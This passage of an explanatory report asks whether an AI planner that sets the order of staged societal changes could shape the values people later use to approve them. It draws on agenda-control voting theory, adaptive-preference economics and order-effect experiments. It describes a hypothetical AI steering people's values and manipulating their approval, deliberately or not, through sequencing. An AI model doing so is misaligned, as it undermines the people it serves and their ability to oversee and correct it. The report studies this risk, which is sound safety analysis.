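# How a planner's choice of the order of changes could shape what people later value

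## What would a planner control by choosing the order of changes?

Here, a *planner* is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that proposes what changes to make and in what order. Modest planners already exist. People ask chatbots for travel itineraries, and engineers ask coding systems to break a project into tasks. A far more capable planner might propose changes to a whole society, such as ending most paid work, adding fifty years to the human lifespan, or handing much of public decision-making to machine advisers. Hardly anyone would agree to all of that in a single vote. A *staged transformation* could avoid this problem by breaking a large change into stages that people live through one after another. Under *stage-by-stage approval*, each stage goes ahead only if the people living at that point approve it.

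Requiring majority approval for each stage seems to protect people well, because a majority that dislikes where the plan is heading can refuse the next stage, and nobody has to take the later stages on trust. But living through a stage changes what people know and what they are used to, and sometimes what they care about. By the time stage four comes up for approval, voters will have lived through stages one to three in an order the planner chose. It is therefore unclear whether their approval protects people's values or gives the planner a less visible way to steer them.

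### The open agency model

In much of the older writing on AI risk, the planner is a single agent. It has internal goals, its plans may be unreadable and so effectively secret, and it carries them out itself, perhaps against opposition. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different design in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). In an *open agency*, some systems generate plans, others evaluate them, and others carry them out, while people choose among the plans.

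Suppose a city wants to rebuild its transport. Officials write the goal as a prompt, and several generative models each return several plans. Most of these are discarded. Other models, independent of the first, compare the remaining plans and look for flaws. The officials read the comparisons and pick a plan. Task-specific agents then carry it out in increments, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate monitors report on the results and the officials revise the plan as they go. No single system both draws up the plan and executes it. Drexler adds that a model of any capability could fill any of these roles, so the scheme allows for a planner far more intelligent than its users.

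Readers disagreed in the comments under Drexler's essay about how much of the choosing people would do. One objected that a process with people in it would be too slow to stop a hostile AI. Another answered that an AI model could check the plans against the users' preferences, since no human can inspect terabytes of machine instructions. Drexler's later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the choice to people, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. The dispute matters less for the question of order, because any model of what people prefer reflects their preferences at some date, and somebody has to pick that date.

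*Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes using feedback from each round of work to revise "both means and ends", so people may change the goal itself after seeing what a stage did. That is sensible project management for a factory or a new drug, but it gets stranger when the project is transforming a society, because the work then affects the people who are revising the goal.

### Why offer the change in stages?

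Even if a planner describes the outcome and asks whether people want it, people often cannot plan the steps themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, notes that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, especially under uncertainty. When a user gives an AI agent only the end goal, the agent chooses the steps and their order.

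The larger obstacle is that people are poor judges of a result well outside their experience. Someone asked in 1990 to approve a pocket computer with a camera, connected to everybody else's, could have read an accurate one-page description and learned almost nothing about what it is like to be fifteen and own one. Missing facts explain part of this, and the rest has to do with where values come from. In a comment under Stuart Armstrong's post *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), a reader argued that many of a person's values rest on experience, which limits how far anyone can extrapolate them to new experiences. The reader compared this to business plans, which have limited value because a firm discovers its opportunities by doing the work.

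Stages are the obvious remedy. People who have lived with the first change for some years know what it is like, and they judge the second from close by. They can also stop. If the plan has a flaw, they may find it while the damage is still small, which is much of the reason Drexler wants agents to act in increments: he expects failures to be less catastrophic that way, even when the techniques for aligning the AI systems are imperfect. (Stopping is weaker than going back, though. A society that has dissolved most of its employers can decline the next stage, but it cannot easily get the employers back.)

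The main alternative to stage-by-stage approval is *whole-path approval*, under which people approve the full sequence of stages, including where it ends, before the first stage begins. The plan has not yet influenced what these people value, but they also know the least about what they are approving. With stage-by-stage approval, people are better informed when they judge the later stages, but by then the earlier stages have influenced their values.

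### The worry in steps

The argument against relying on stage-by-stage approval runs as follows.

1. People judge each proposed stage with the knowledge, habits and values they have at the time.
2. Living through a stage changes some of that knowledge and some of those habits and values.
3. So the people who judge a later stage may judge it differently than they would have if the earlier stages had come in another order.
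4. The planner picks the order.
5. So the planner picks, at least in part, the judges of every stage after the first.

None of this requires lies, threats or bad intent. A planner that sorted the stages by cost would also pick the judges, even if no one meant it to. Step 4 needs a qualification in an open agency, where people choose among several plans and so among several orders, but they can still choose only from the orders they are offered.

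The argument depends mostly on step 2. If living through a stage changed only what people know, the planner would be picking better-informed judges, and few people would mind. The problem arises if it changes what they want. How often that happens, and whether the order makes a difference, are empirical questions. An *order effect* is a difference in judgement or outcome that comes only from the order in which people meet the same things. Without order effects, the conclusion in step 5 would be harmless.

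The worst case is a *self-endorsing outcome*, in which people approve of the end state after the path to it has shaped their values. A comment under *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives an extreme version, which it calls the Murder-Gandhi thought experiment. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) A person makes a long series of small changes to his own character, each of which looks like a reasonable trade, such as becoming a little more resistant to blackmail. After a million changes he is a psychopath, and on reflection he considers this a good result, so asking whether he approves would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

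Another commenter on Armstrong's post joked about how hard it is to say which step in a chain of value changes someone should refuse. In the joke, a man shows a young AI a chain that ends badly and tells it that extrapolation should not work like that. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule against it. He admits he isn't smart enough and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees to do so if he first states the general rule for which upgrades are safe.

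These stories are about accumulation, a somewhat different problem from order. Enough small steps might change a person a great deal in any order. The narrower claim about order is that the same steps may end in approval in some sequences and refusal in others.

A plan also shouldn't be faulted for every change in people's values, since values shift over a lifetime even without an AI planner. Its effects should be compared with a *no-action baseline*, which is how people's values would have developed if the system had done nothing. Some departures from that baseline are welcome, as when someone learns more and gives up an old prejudice. A *legitimate value change* happens in a way that leaves the new values with authority, and theories differ on which ways qualify. Whether a planner would seek illegitimate changes depends partly on its design. It has an *influence incentive* if its objective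 makes changing people's values part of its best strategy.

### Order, and three other things a planner may control

A planner who chooses the order of changes would probably also hold other powers that are easy to confuse with it. The planner may decide which changes are in the plan, how fast they come (how long people live with one stage before the next arrives), and when to ask for approval. The planner could ask in the first difficult year of a change or ten years on, and could ask once for the whole plan or separately for each part.

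Any of these could sway a verdict even if the order of changes stayed the same. The last one shows how. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that when total resources could grow a thousandfold, rivals have less reason to fight over their shares, but a footnote limits the argument to "a single, large move (not a series of small steps)". Under the logarithmic utility assumed in the footnote, every doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. Using natural logarithms, a thousandfold expansion with constant shares is worth about 6.9 to each party, while moving from a 50% share to a 90% share is worth about 0.6. In a single vote on the whole expansion, growth therefore matters far more than shares. If the planner instead splits the expansion into steps of 10%, with a vote on each, there are about 73 votes. Each step is worth only about 0.1, so the same change in shares is worth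 about six times as much as the growth being voted on. The planner has changed the size of the question without changing anyone's values.

To isolate the effect of order, we can compare two plans with the same changes, the same number of years for each, and a vote at the same point before every stage. The changes might be machine advisers for public decisions, the end of most paid work, and much longer lives. In one plan, the advisers come first and help people consider whether to end most paid work. In the other, paid work goes first, and people who no longer have jobs decide whether to take on the advisers. If the two populations end up approving different things, the order caused the difference. From here on, this report focuses on that comparison and discusses the other three powers only where they interact with it.

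Three stages can be ordered in six ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Technology rules out many of these orders because some changes are prerequisites for others, but a planner could still have a large number to choose from.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, described two neglected problems, the first of which is that helpful AI systems could corrupt human values by accident. Machine learning systems that perform well on inputs like those in their training can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, or on inputs crafted to fool them. Dai suggested that human values may likewise be sensible within a small region of familiar situations and close to random outside it. AI systems could push people out of that region by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or by finding arguments that are wrong but extremely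 persuasive.

In the second problem, the corruption is deliberate. When many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

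One critic replied that the analogy with machine learning is weak, because people can reason explicitly and should notice when they are in unfamiliar situations. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning sometimes catch each other's errors, but pointed out that motivated thinking can bias both in the same direction. He doubted that this check would work against an optimiser much stronger than another human.

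A staged transformation reasonably answers part of the first problem, since it slows change and gives people time for their moral thinking to catch up. But whoever draws up the plan still chooses the order of the changes. If that order shapes the values people later use to judge it, it could be a case of either problem, depending on whether anyone intended that effect.

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that order matters because early AI-driven changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and which tools are available, and so affect how every later change goes. It describes three hypothetical paths. In the first, AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough produces superintelligent agents in a world much like today's. In the second, AI speeds up the economy first. Society learns by trial and error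 to handle capable agents, but may also end up with a large unemployed class and new people in charge. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

Forethought suggests that the sequence "might be pretty malleable", since people could invest in some technologies before others and try to speed up or slow down their adoption. It leans towards putting changes to information and decision-making early, because they might equip people to deal with everything after. But it warns that AI systems embedded in people's platforms and decisions could manipulate them instead. This path matters most for stage-by-stage approval because it starts with the change that most alters how people judge. The article offers its paths as illustrations, without data, and focuses on how competently the world will handle later challenges. It does not discuss whether later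 approval still counts when earlier stages have changed the people giving it.

Drexler has written little about the order of changes. The essays listed in *AI Prospects*, Drexler's newsletter, from June 2024 to June 2025 cover software, arms races, structured transparency and military strategy, and no title indicates that an essay is about order. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a long-time reader, lists "which kinds of impact come first" among the matters Drexler mostly leaves open. It also raises the question of what choices people have about what to automate first, and what would make those choices good. In an open agency, the officials would presumably ask the planning models that question.

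## Can the order alone decide what people end up approving?

The order of proposals can decide a vote even when the voters' values never change. Political scientists and economists showed this with models of committees and legislatures, where someone has to choose which proposals come up and when. These models leave out any change that an early stage might make to the voters, so they show how much the order alone can affect the outcome.

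### Majorities that run in circles

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with three voters and four policies. Suppose the voters sit on a town council, and the policies are uses for a plot of public land that is currently a meadow. They rank the options like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | meadow | car park | library | pool |
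| Member 2 | library | pool | meadow | car park |
| Member 3 | pool | meadow | car park | library |

The car park would lose a direct vote against the meadow by three votes to none. Suppose the chair wants the car park anyway, and the members treat each vote as if it were the last. The chair first proposes the pool, which beats the meadow because members 2 and 3 prefer it. The library then beats the pool with the votes of members 1 and 2, and the car park beats the library with the votes of members 1 and 3. The town ends up with the car park, even though every member prefers the meadow they started with.

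Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. A majority prefers the pool to the meadow, the library to the pool, the car park to the library, and the meadow to the car park. The meadow, pool and library also form a smaller circle, because a majority prefers the meadow to the library. If only those three were on the agenda, a chair could get any of them approved by holding it back until the final vote, where it would face the one option it can beat.

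McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such circles can include every possible policy. In the model, policies are points on a map, with (say) the tax rate on one axis and the retirement age on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. Unless some policy can beat or tie every other, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other.

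A planner can lead three voters, by majority vote, to a policy that leaves all of them much worse off. Suppose the voters' favourite points form an equilateral triangle and the policy starts in the middle. The planner draws a line through two of the voters' favourite points and proposes moving the policy almost to its mirror image on the other side. The exact mirror image would be as far from both voters as the current policy. Stopping slightly short brings the policy a little closer to them, so they vote yes and outvote the third. The planner then does the same with the second pair and the third pair, and repeats the cycle. After six votes, the policy has moved about three times the length of the triangle's side. Its distance from each voter's favourite point has grown from roughly 0.6 side lengths to between 2.5 and 3.5. Another six votes move it three side lengths further, and the process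 can continue without limit.

The result holds even if voters don't judge policies by distance. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that people's preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. McKelvey found that someone can then usually design a series of two-way votes that ends at virtually any policy, even one that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

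Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a majority towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central. The walk out of the triangle is consistent with this, since it takes a series of precisely placed and increasingly odd proposals. A very capable planner might be unusually good at finding such proposals, but voters might start to wonder why each one was so strange.

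In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe how their large flying club chose its fleet of aircraft. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the rest, and the club would meet once to decide by majority vote. They could not vote on a few hundred fleets in pairs in one evening, so somebody had to break the choice into questions and put the questions in order. Plott and Levine had views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

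One meeting is weak evidence, because nobody saw what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. Plott and Levine concluded only that controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances". They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was, or exactly which principles lay behind the influence.

### Voters who look ahead

The chair's task was easy because the council members ignored what would come next. Suppose instead that they know the whole agenda and work backwards from the last vote. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast studied such voters in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) and concluded that how a group builds its agenda limits what a majority can choose.

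The limit Shepsle and Weingast published in 1984 uses a relation called covering. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. The meadow covers the car park because it beats the car park, and the only option that beats the meadow, the pool, beats the car park too. They showed that a chair who must announce the agenda in advance can't get foresighted voters to accept a policy that the starting policy covers, so the chair can't move them from the meadow to the car park.

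Suppose the chair likes the library second best, then the pool, then the meadow. She can still get the library by announcing two votes, with the library first and the pool second. The members can see that if they reject the library, the pool will beat the meadow. A majority prefers the library to the pool, so they accept the library. Because the members look ahead, the chair doesn't get her favourite option, but she still gets one that a majority likes less than the meadow. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out exactly which outcomes voters who look ahead will accept, and found that the uncovered policies can include some that they won't.

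These limits apply to one type of agenda, in which each new proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. A later paper, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, points out that real committees and legislatures often use other types, and that a chair who can use any of them has more influence, even over strategic voters.

Ali and colleagues changed a different assumption. In their model, the chair announces nothing in advance and picks each proposal after seeing the last vote. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to later proposals, so it isn't obvious whether she gains.

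In the council example, the chair gains everything. Suppose there are three rounds. In the last round, the chair will propose her favourite among the options that can beat the current one. She will propose the pool if the current option is the meadow, the library if it is the pool, and the car park if it is the library. Members 1 and 3 can use this to work out where the first vote, between the meadow and the pool, will lead. If the pool passes, the two remaining rounds lead through the library to the car park. If it fails, two rounds starting from the meadow only get as far as the library. Both members prefer the car park to the library, so they vote for the pool, even though it is member 1's least favourite option. The council ends up with the car park, although everyone foresaw this and would rather have kept the meadow.

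Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, the chair is guaranteed to get her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. Almost all problems are manipulable when policies are points in a space with three or more dimensions, and allowing transfers between voters makes any problem manipulable. With transfers and simple majority voting, three rounds are enough.

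A planner that proposes each stage after seeing how people voted on the last one is in much the same position as this chair. The comparison is imperfect because voters in the model care only about the final policy, while people in a staged transformation have to live through every stage. The chair also has no rivals, whereas in an open agency other planners might propose the meadow.

The chair's success also depends on a deadline. If anyone could reopen the question of the car park, all three members would vote to bring the meadow back. Ali and colleagues note that being able to reconsider forever severely limits the chair in models that allow it, and they conclude that a strategic chair has reason to invent excuses for a deadline. A planner that could change what the members value wouldn't need a deadline, since the members might no longer want the meadow.

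### When a stage changes the people voting

Consider an invented society in which everyone cares about two things, privacy and closeness to other people. They give privacy a weight of *w* and closeness a weight of 1 − *w*, so the score of a proposal is

score = *w* × (change in privacy) + (1 − *w*) × (change in closeness).

People approve a proposal if its score is above zero, and *w* starts at 0.5. A planner has three proposals. X is a device that lets friends see each other's moods, Y is a right to go through public life anonymously, and Z is a device that lets friends see each other's thoughts.

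| Proposal | Closeness | Privacy | Weight on privacy after living with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +6 | −5 | 0.3 |
| Y | −5 | +6 | 0.7 |
| Z | +9 | −12 | stays at 0.3 if people have already adopted X |

X and Y both score +0.5 at the starting weights, so people will approve whichever one the planner offers first. If they adopt X, they get used to being close to others and come to care less about privacy. Y now scores 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7, so they refuse it. They are also more pleased with X than they expected, since it scores 2.7 at their new weights. If the planner offers Y first, people instead come to value Y at 2.7 and refuse X at −1.7.

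The two plans put the same proposals to the same people, with the same number of votes. One society ends up with the mood device and the other with anonymity, and each thinks the other has made a mistake. This is an order effect in the strict sense, and both outcomes are self-endorsing.

At the starting weights, Z scores −1.5, and people would refuse it. After living with X, they score Z at 2.7 and approve it. Together, X and Z reduce privacy by 17 points and increase closeness by 15, so the starting population would score the pair at −1.0 and refuse it, while people who have lived with X score it at 5.4.

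With three proposals there are six orders. If the planner offers each proposal once, they come out as follows:

| Order offered | What people adopt | Score at the starting weights | Score at the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X and Z | −1.0 | 5.4 |
| X, Z, Y | X and Z | −1.0 | 5.4 |
| Z, X, Y | X | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Y, X, Z | Y | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Y, Z, X | Y | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Z, Y, X | Y | 0.5 | 2.7 |

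The planner has two powers in this table. It can reach an outcome that the starting population would refuse, as it does by putting X before Z, and it can choose among several self-endorsing outcomes, as it does by starting with X or Y. The council chair had a version of the first power, but she needed a divided council and a deadline. The planner needs neither, because everyone agrees at every vote and people who get the chance to reconsider will vote to keep what they have.

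The outcome that scores best under the final weights is also the only one the starting population would reject. A planner that ranked outcomes by how much people approved of them at the end would choose X and Z.

Foresight helps people avoid ending up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. If the starting population can predict that X will change their weights and that the planner will then propose Z, they know that approving X means approving both, at −1.0, and they will refuse. But they then lose X, which they would have liked on its own, unless they can stop their future selves from accepting Z. They also have to predict how living with a device will change what they care about, which is harder than the council members' task of counting votes.

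Foresight does much less to stop the planner from choosing between X and Y. Even if the starting population predicts both futures perfectly, it scores each at 0.5 and has no reason to refuse either. If it scored Y slightly higher, it could refuse X and wait for Y, but only if it trusted the planner to offer Y.

The example doesn't depend on large changes in values either. After X, people refuse Y once the weight on privacy falls below 5/11, or about 0.45, and approve Z once it falls below 3/7, or about 0.43. So the planner has both powers if living with X moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.42. But the votes are easy to flip because the scores start close to zero. If X and Y had each scored +3 at the start, turning people against either would take a bigger shift.

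Stage-by-stage approval also prevents people from adopting both X and Y. Together, the two bring one point of privacy and one point of closeness, so the pair scores exactly 1.0 whatever weights people have. The starting population prefers the pair to X or Y alone and would approve it in a single vote. But when people vote on one proposal at a time, adopting either one turns them against the other. Seen this way, voting in stages is a bigger problem than the order of the stages, since both orders miss the outcome that people wanted most at the start.

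### When the order would not matter

Suppose the weight on privacy stays at 0.5 no matter what people experience. Then X and Y pass wherever they come in the sequence, and Z always fails. All six orders end with X and Y approved, so the planner's choice of order makes no difference.

Fixed values don't always stop the order from affecting the outcome. The council members had fixed values, but their majority preferences formed a circle, which the chair could exploit by choosing the order of votes. The example avoids this problem because everyone has the same weights. It also assumes that the scores add up, so the value of Y doesn't depend on whether people already have X. That may not hold for real changes. For example, people with stable values could refuse to end paid work before generous public incomes are introduced and approve it afterwards, because the order changes the facts they are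 judging.

Even when values change, every order can lead to the same outcome. Suppose X reduced privacy by only 2 points instead of 5, and Y reduced closeness by only 2. Each change would then pass, with a score of 0.4, even among people who had lived with the other, so both orders would end with both changes in place.

The people might still differ. If the latest change influences their weights most, those who adopted Y last put 0.7 on privacy and those who adopted X last put 0.3. They live under the same arrangements but will vote differently when the planner proposes Z. The order is irrelevant only if every order leads to both the same changes and the same values. This could happen if the effects of living with a stage wear off after some years, or if people who have experienced all the stages come to the same view of them. The next section examines the evidence on whether real judgements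 shift and stay shifted in this way.

### Paths made of improvements

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied a version of this problem for consumers since the early 1970s. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy also shapes those preferences. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He answers that the rod may still be useful to someone who knows how its length changes with the table.

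The law he proposes is that people have *adaptive preferences*, meaning that if they live in situation A but would rather be in situation B, they will still prefer B to A after they have moved to B and got used to it. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once settled there. Fixed preferences are a special case. The people in the privacy example also have adaptive preferences, since they go on endorsing every change they adopt.

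An *improvement sequence* is a series of situations in which a person prefers each one to the one before, judging by the preferences they formed in that earlier situation. This is stage-by-stage approval for a single person. Going from the starting point to X, and then adding Z to X, is an improvement sequence.

Von Weizsäcker wanted to know whether a sequence like this could lead back to its starting point. If it could, someone might approve every step and gain nothing, which would make "improvement" meaningless. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, explains that this can happen to people whose preferences are "anti-adaptive", meaning that they come to think less of whatever they have. If living with the mood device made people care more about privacy, raising privacy's weight to 0.7, X would score −1.7 and they would vote to scrap it. Once it was gone,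 their weights would drift back to 0.5, X would look attractive again, and the planner could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Adaptive preferences seem to prevent this, because each step makes people more attached to where they have arrived. In the summary of a later article, von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, writes that improvement sequences are free of circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The 2013 draft gives the conditions that this claim needs. Its first theorem is that adaptive preferences rule out circular improvement sequences provided that preferences also meet three requirements:

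- **Continuity:** a strict preference survives small enough changes in the options and in the person's tastes.
- **Non-satiation:** people prefer a basket with more of everything in it.
- **Regularity:** take a basket of goods and two different sets of tastes, and for each set draw the curve of baskets that the person likes exactly as much. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at that basket.

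For cases with more than two goods, von Weizsäcker strengthens the regularity requirement. Roughly, if a person can get from one basket to another through a third, they must also be able to get there through some mixture of the starting and final baskets.

He uses an example with three baskets, A, B and C, to show that adaptive preferences alone don't rule out cycles. From best to worst, someone used to A ranks them B, A, C, someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive because a person who moves from A to B, B to C or C to A still prefers the new basket to the old one after the move. Yet A to B to C and back to A is an improvement sequence. A staged transformation may look more like these three separate baskets than like a smooth range of consumer goods, because a society can't adopt a right to anonymity one percent at a time,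 so the theorem may not apply to it.

The general proof is harder, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for people whose satisfaction can be measured on a single scale. Suppose that any situation feels best to those who are used to it. Each step of an improvement sequence then raises a person's satisfaction when they move to something they prefer, and raises it again or leaves it unchanged as they get used to it. Because satisfaction rises with every step, the sequence can't return to where it started. In the privacy example, the satisfaction score goes from 0 to 0.5 when people adopt X, to 2.7 as they get used to it, and to 5.4 when they add Z, although the starting population would still refuse the result.

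Ruling out circles therefore doesn't determine what people end up approving. Neither the sequence that ends with X and Z nor the one that ends with Y contains a circle, so the planner still chooses between them.

Von Weizsäcker's second theorem shows that a planner might be able to lead people to many different end points. Suppose that improvement sequences never run in circles, and that a consumer with a given budget always settles on the same basket, whatever tastes they began with. Then a function V exists that ranks all baskets, and an improvement sequence leads from one basket to another exactly when V is higher at the second. Von Weizsäcker wants this result because it is close to what economists had with fixed preferences. V also determines where someone ends up if they choose freely from everything they can afford. But people who vote on a planner's proposals can only accept or refuse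 what it offers, and by the theorem the planner can lead them to any basket that ranks higher than the one they have, if it can supply the goods along the way.

The theorem also doesn't show whether people should want to follow such a sequence. To treat a sequence of approved steps as progress, von Weizsäcker relies on his Improvement Axiom, which assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying put, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way, as long as they expect not to end up back where they started. He considers this a rather weak assumption, and for a consumer with a rising income it probably is. It is much stronger in the privacy example, where the starting population would have to choose the path to X and Z even though they think the outcome is worse than what they have. Anyone who shares their reluctance rejects the axiom, at least in this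 case.

Von Weizsäcker denies the starting preferences a veto because he thinks people resist change so strongly that a society which put every project to a majority vote would stagnate. In his view, progress comes partly from "preference entrepreneurs" such as Steve Jobs, who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but are glad of afterwards. A planner that puts X before Z may likewise be helping people overcome their own conservatism. But the mathematics would be the same if Z were a terrible idea that people could come to approve of.

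Von Weizsäcker is more wary when a consumer can settle on different baskets depending on their initial tastes. He describes a consumer with two stable end points, A and B, within the same budget. B ranks higher on V, but a consumer at A doesn't want to leave because every small affordable move looks like a loss. Consumers drift to A or B depending on which side of a dividing line they start on. He calls this line a watershed, and a seller can profit by nudging someone across it toward A, the inferior end point. He thinks whole countries get stuck too. Britain, Germany and Switzerland finance health care in quite different ways, and each population strongly prefers its own system. He guesses that two of the three could do better by switching but never will.

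He suggests judging the legitimacy of advertising by whether it keeps people at an inferior end point where they would not have settled without it. Cigarette advertising might fail this test, since a smoker who has settled at A may need help to reach B. The same test could be applied to a planner's choice of the first stage, and a planner that steered people to A when B was available and better would fail it. The test can't settle the choice between the mood device and anonymity, because if the planner offers one proposal at a time, no improvement sequence leads from either outcome to the other, and the theory does not rank them.

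## Do people's judgements depend on the order of cases and on living with a change?

In the invented society above, the planner could control what people ended up approving if living with the mood device lowered the weight they gave privacy from 0.50 to just 0.42. It is hard to test whether experience shifts real people's values that far, and whether the shift lasts, because nobody can take one society through the same changes in two different orders. Instead, psychologists have presented short moral stories in different orders and seen people's answers change, and transport researchers have followed cities that introduced a road charge most residents opposed.

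People may think better of a change after it arrives for at least three reasons. They may have learned something, for instance that the change is less of a burden than they feared. They may be rationalising, which means talking themselves into liking something because they can't avoid it. Or their values may have changed, so they weigh the same facts differently.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are learning, their opinions should change when something surprises them, and anyone who had known the facts in advance should have reached the same verdict. If they are rationalising, they should start as soon as they feel stuck, before they have learned much, and do it less if the change becomes avoidable again. If their values have changed, the effect should carry over to other questions, since someone who has come to care less about privacy will care less about it everywhere.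 A planner can use the mood device to prepare people for the thought-reading one only if the effect carries over in this way.

### The order of moral dilemmas

Philosophers have long argued about two stories in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In *Switch*, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In *Push*, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man, although both acts kill one person to save five.

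Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of stories like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which story came first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that people who read Push first said it was wrong and then tended to judge Switch about as harshly, while people who read Switch first accepted it but still rejected Push. The order affected the philosophers about as much as the comparison groups. Until then, almost all such results had come from lay people, and some philosophers had argued that they might not apply to trained experts. A guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, calls this position the expertise defence.

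The usual reason for treating the two stories differently is the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether they agreed with this doctrine. All the philosophers had read the same stories by then, but 62% of those who started with Switch endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who started with Push.

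The gap was bigger when the researchers also varied the order of a pair of stories about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When both pairs were in the order that led people to judge the stories differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the order that led people to judge them alike. Ethics specialists were no more consistent, at 62% and 29%.

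This would matter more to a planner than the verdicts on individual stories, because people can apply a principle to proposals that nobody has made yet. But the result didn't replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Instead of Push, some read *Drop*, in which pulling a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path.

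| Story | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect on Switch is big enough to matter in a vote, because it moves the average from the good side of neutral to the bad side.

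Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by telling half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each story, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems and those who said they'd had a stable opinion before the study. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two stories equally when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

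This time, the order of cases made little difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine. 59% did after starting with Switch, and 62% did after starting with Push or Drop. That small difference is in the opposite direction from the one in 2012. The follow-up can't rule out the earlier result, because only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original. Still, there is now much better evidence that order changes people's verdicts on borderline cases than that it changes their principles.

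The stories people read did affect their principles. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who read Drop, although the doctrine applies equally to a shove and a lever. Wording had a larger effect in another part of the study, where philosophers chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options gave the number of people who would die, 79% chose the risky response, compared with 32% when the same options gave the number who would be saved. A planner that writes the descriptions and decides what goes into the plan might therefore have less need to control the order.

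In these experiments, the order of cases also did more to turn people against a mild proposal than to make them more accepting of a harsh one. Reading Switch first made people only slightly more tolerant of Push, which they still rated well on the bad side of neutral. Reading Push first reduced their tolerance of Switch much more. These ratings go against a common fear about gradual plans, that accepting something mild prepares people for something harsh.

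None of the three explanations fits these results well. The stories give readers no new information about the world. In a comment under Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless suggested that reading Push first may make it more noticeable that flipping the switch is also an action. That would be a kind of learning, but people who had learned from both stories ought to agree by the end, and in 2012 the philosophers didn't. They also had nothing unavoidable to rationalise, and it would be odd if anyone's values had changed in the minute between two stories. Schwitzgebel suspects that people want to be consistent with the answer they have just given.

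An order effect might last for a whole career. The philosopher Mike Otsuka, commenting on the same post, quoted his own article about a family of trolley cases in which the side track loops back. He wondered whether philosophers accept turning the trolley in these cases only because of the case they happened to meet first. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they end up with. This informal check is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the effect disappears once people have years to think.

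### When the bad cases become rare

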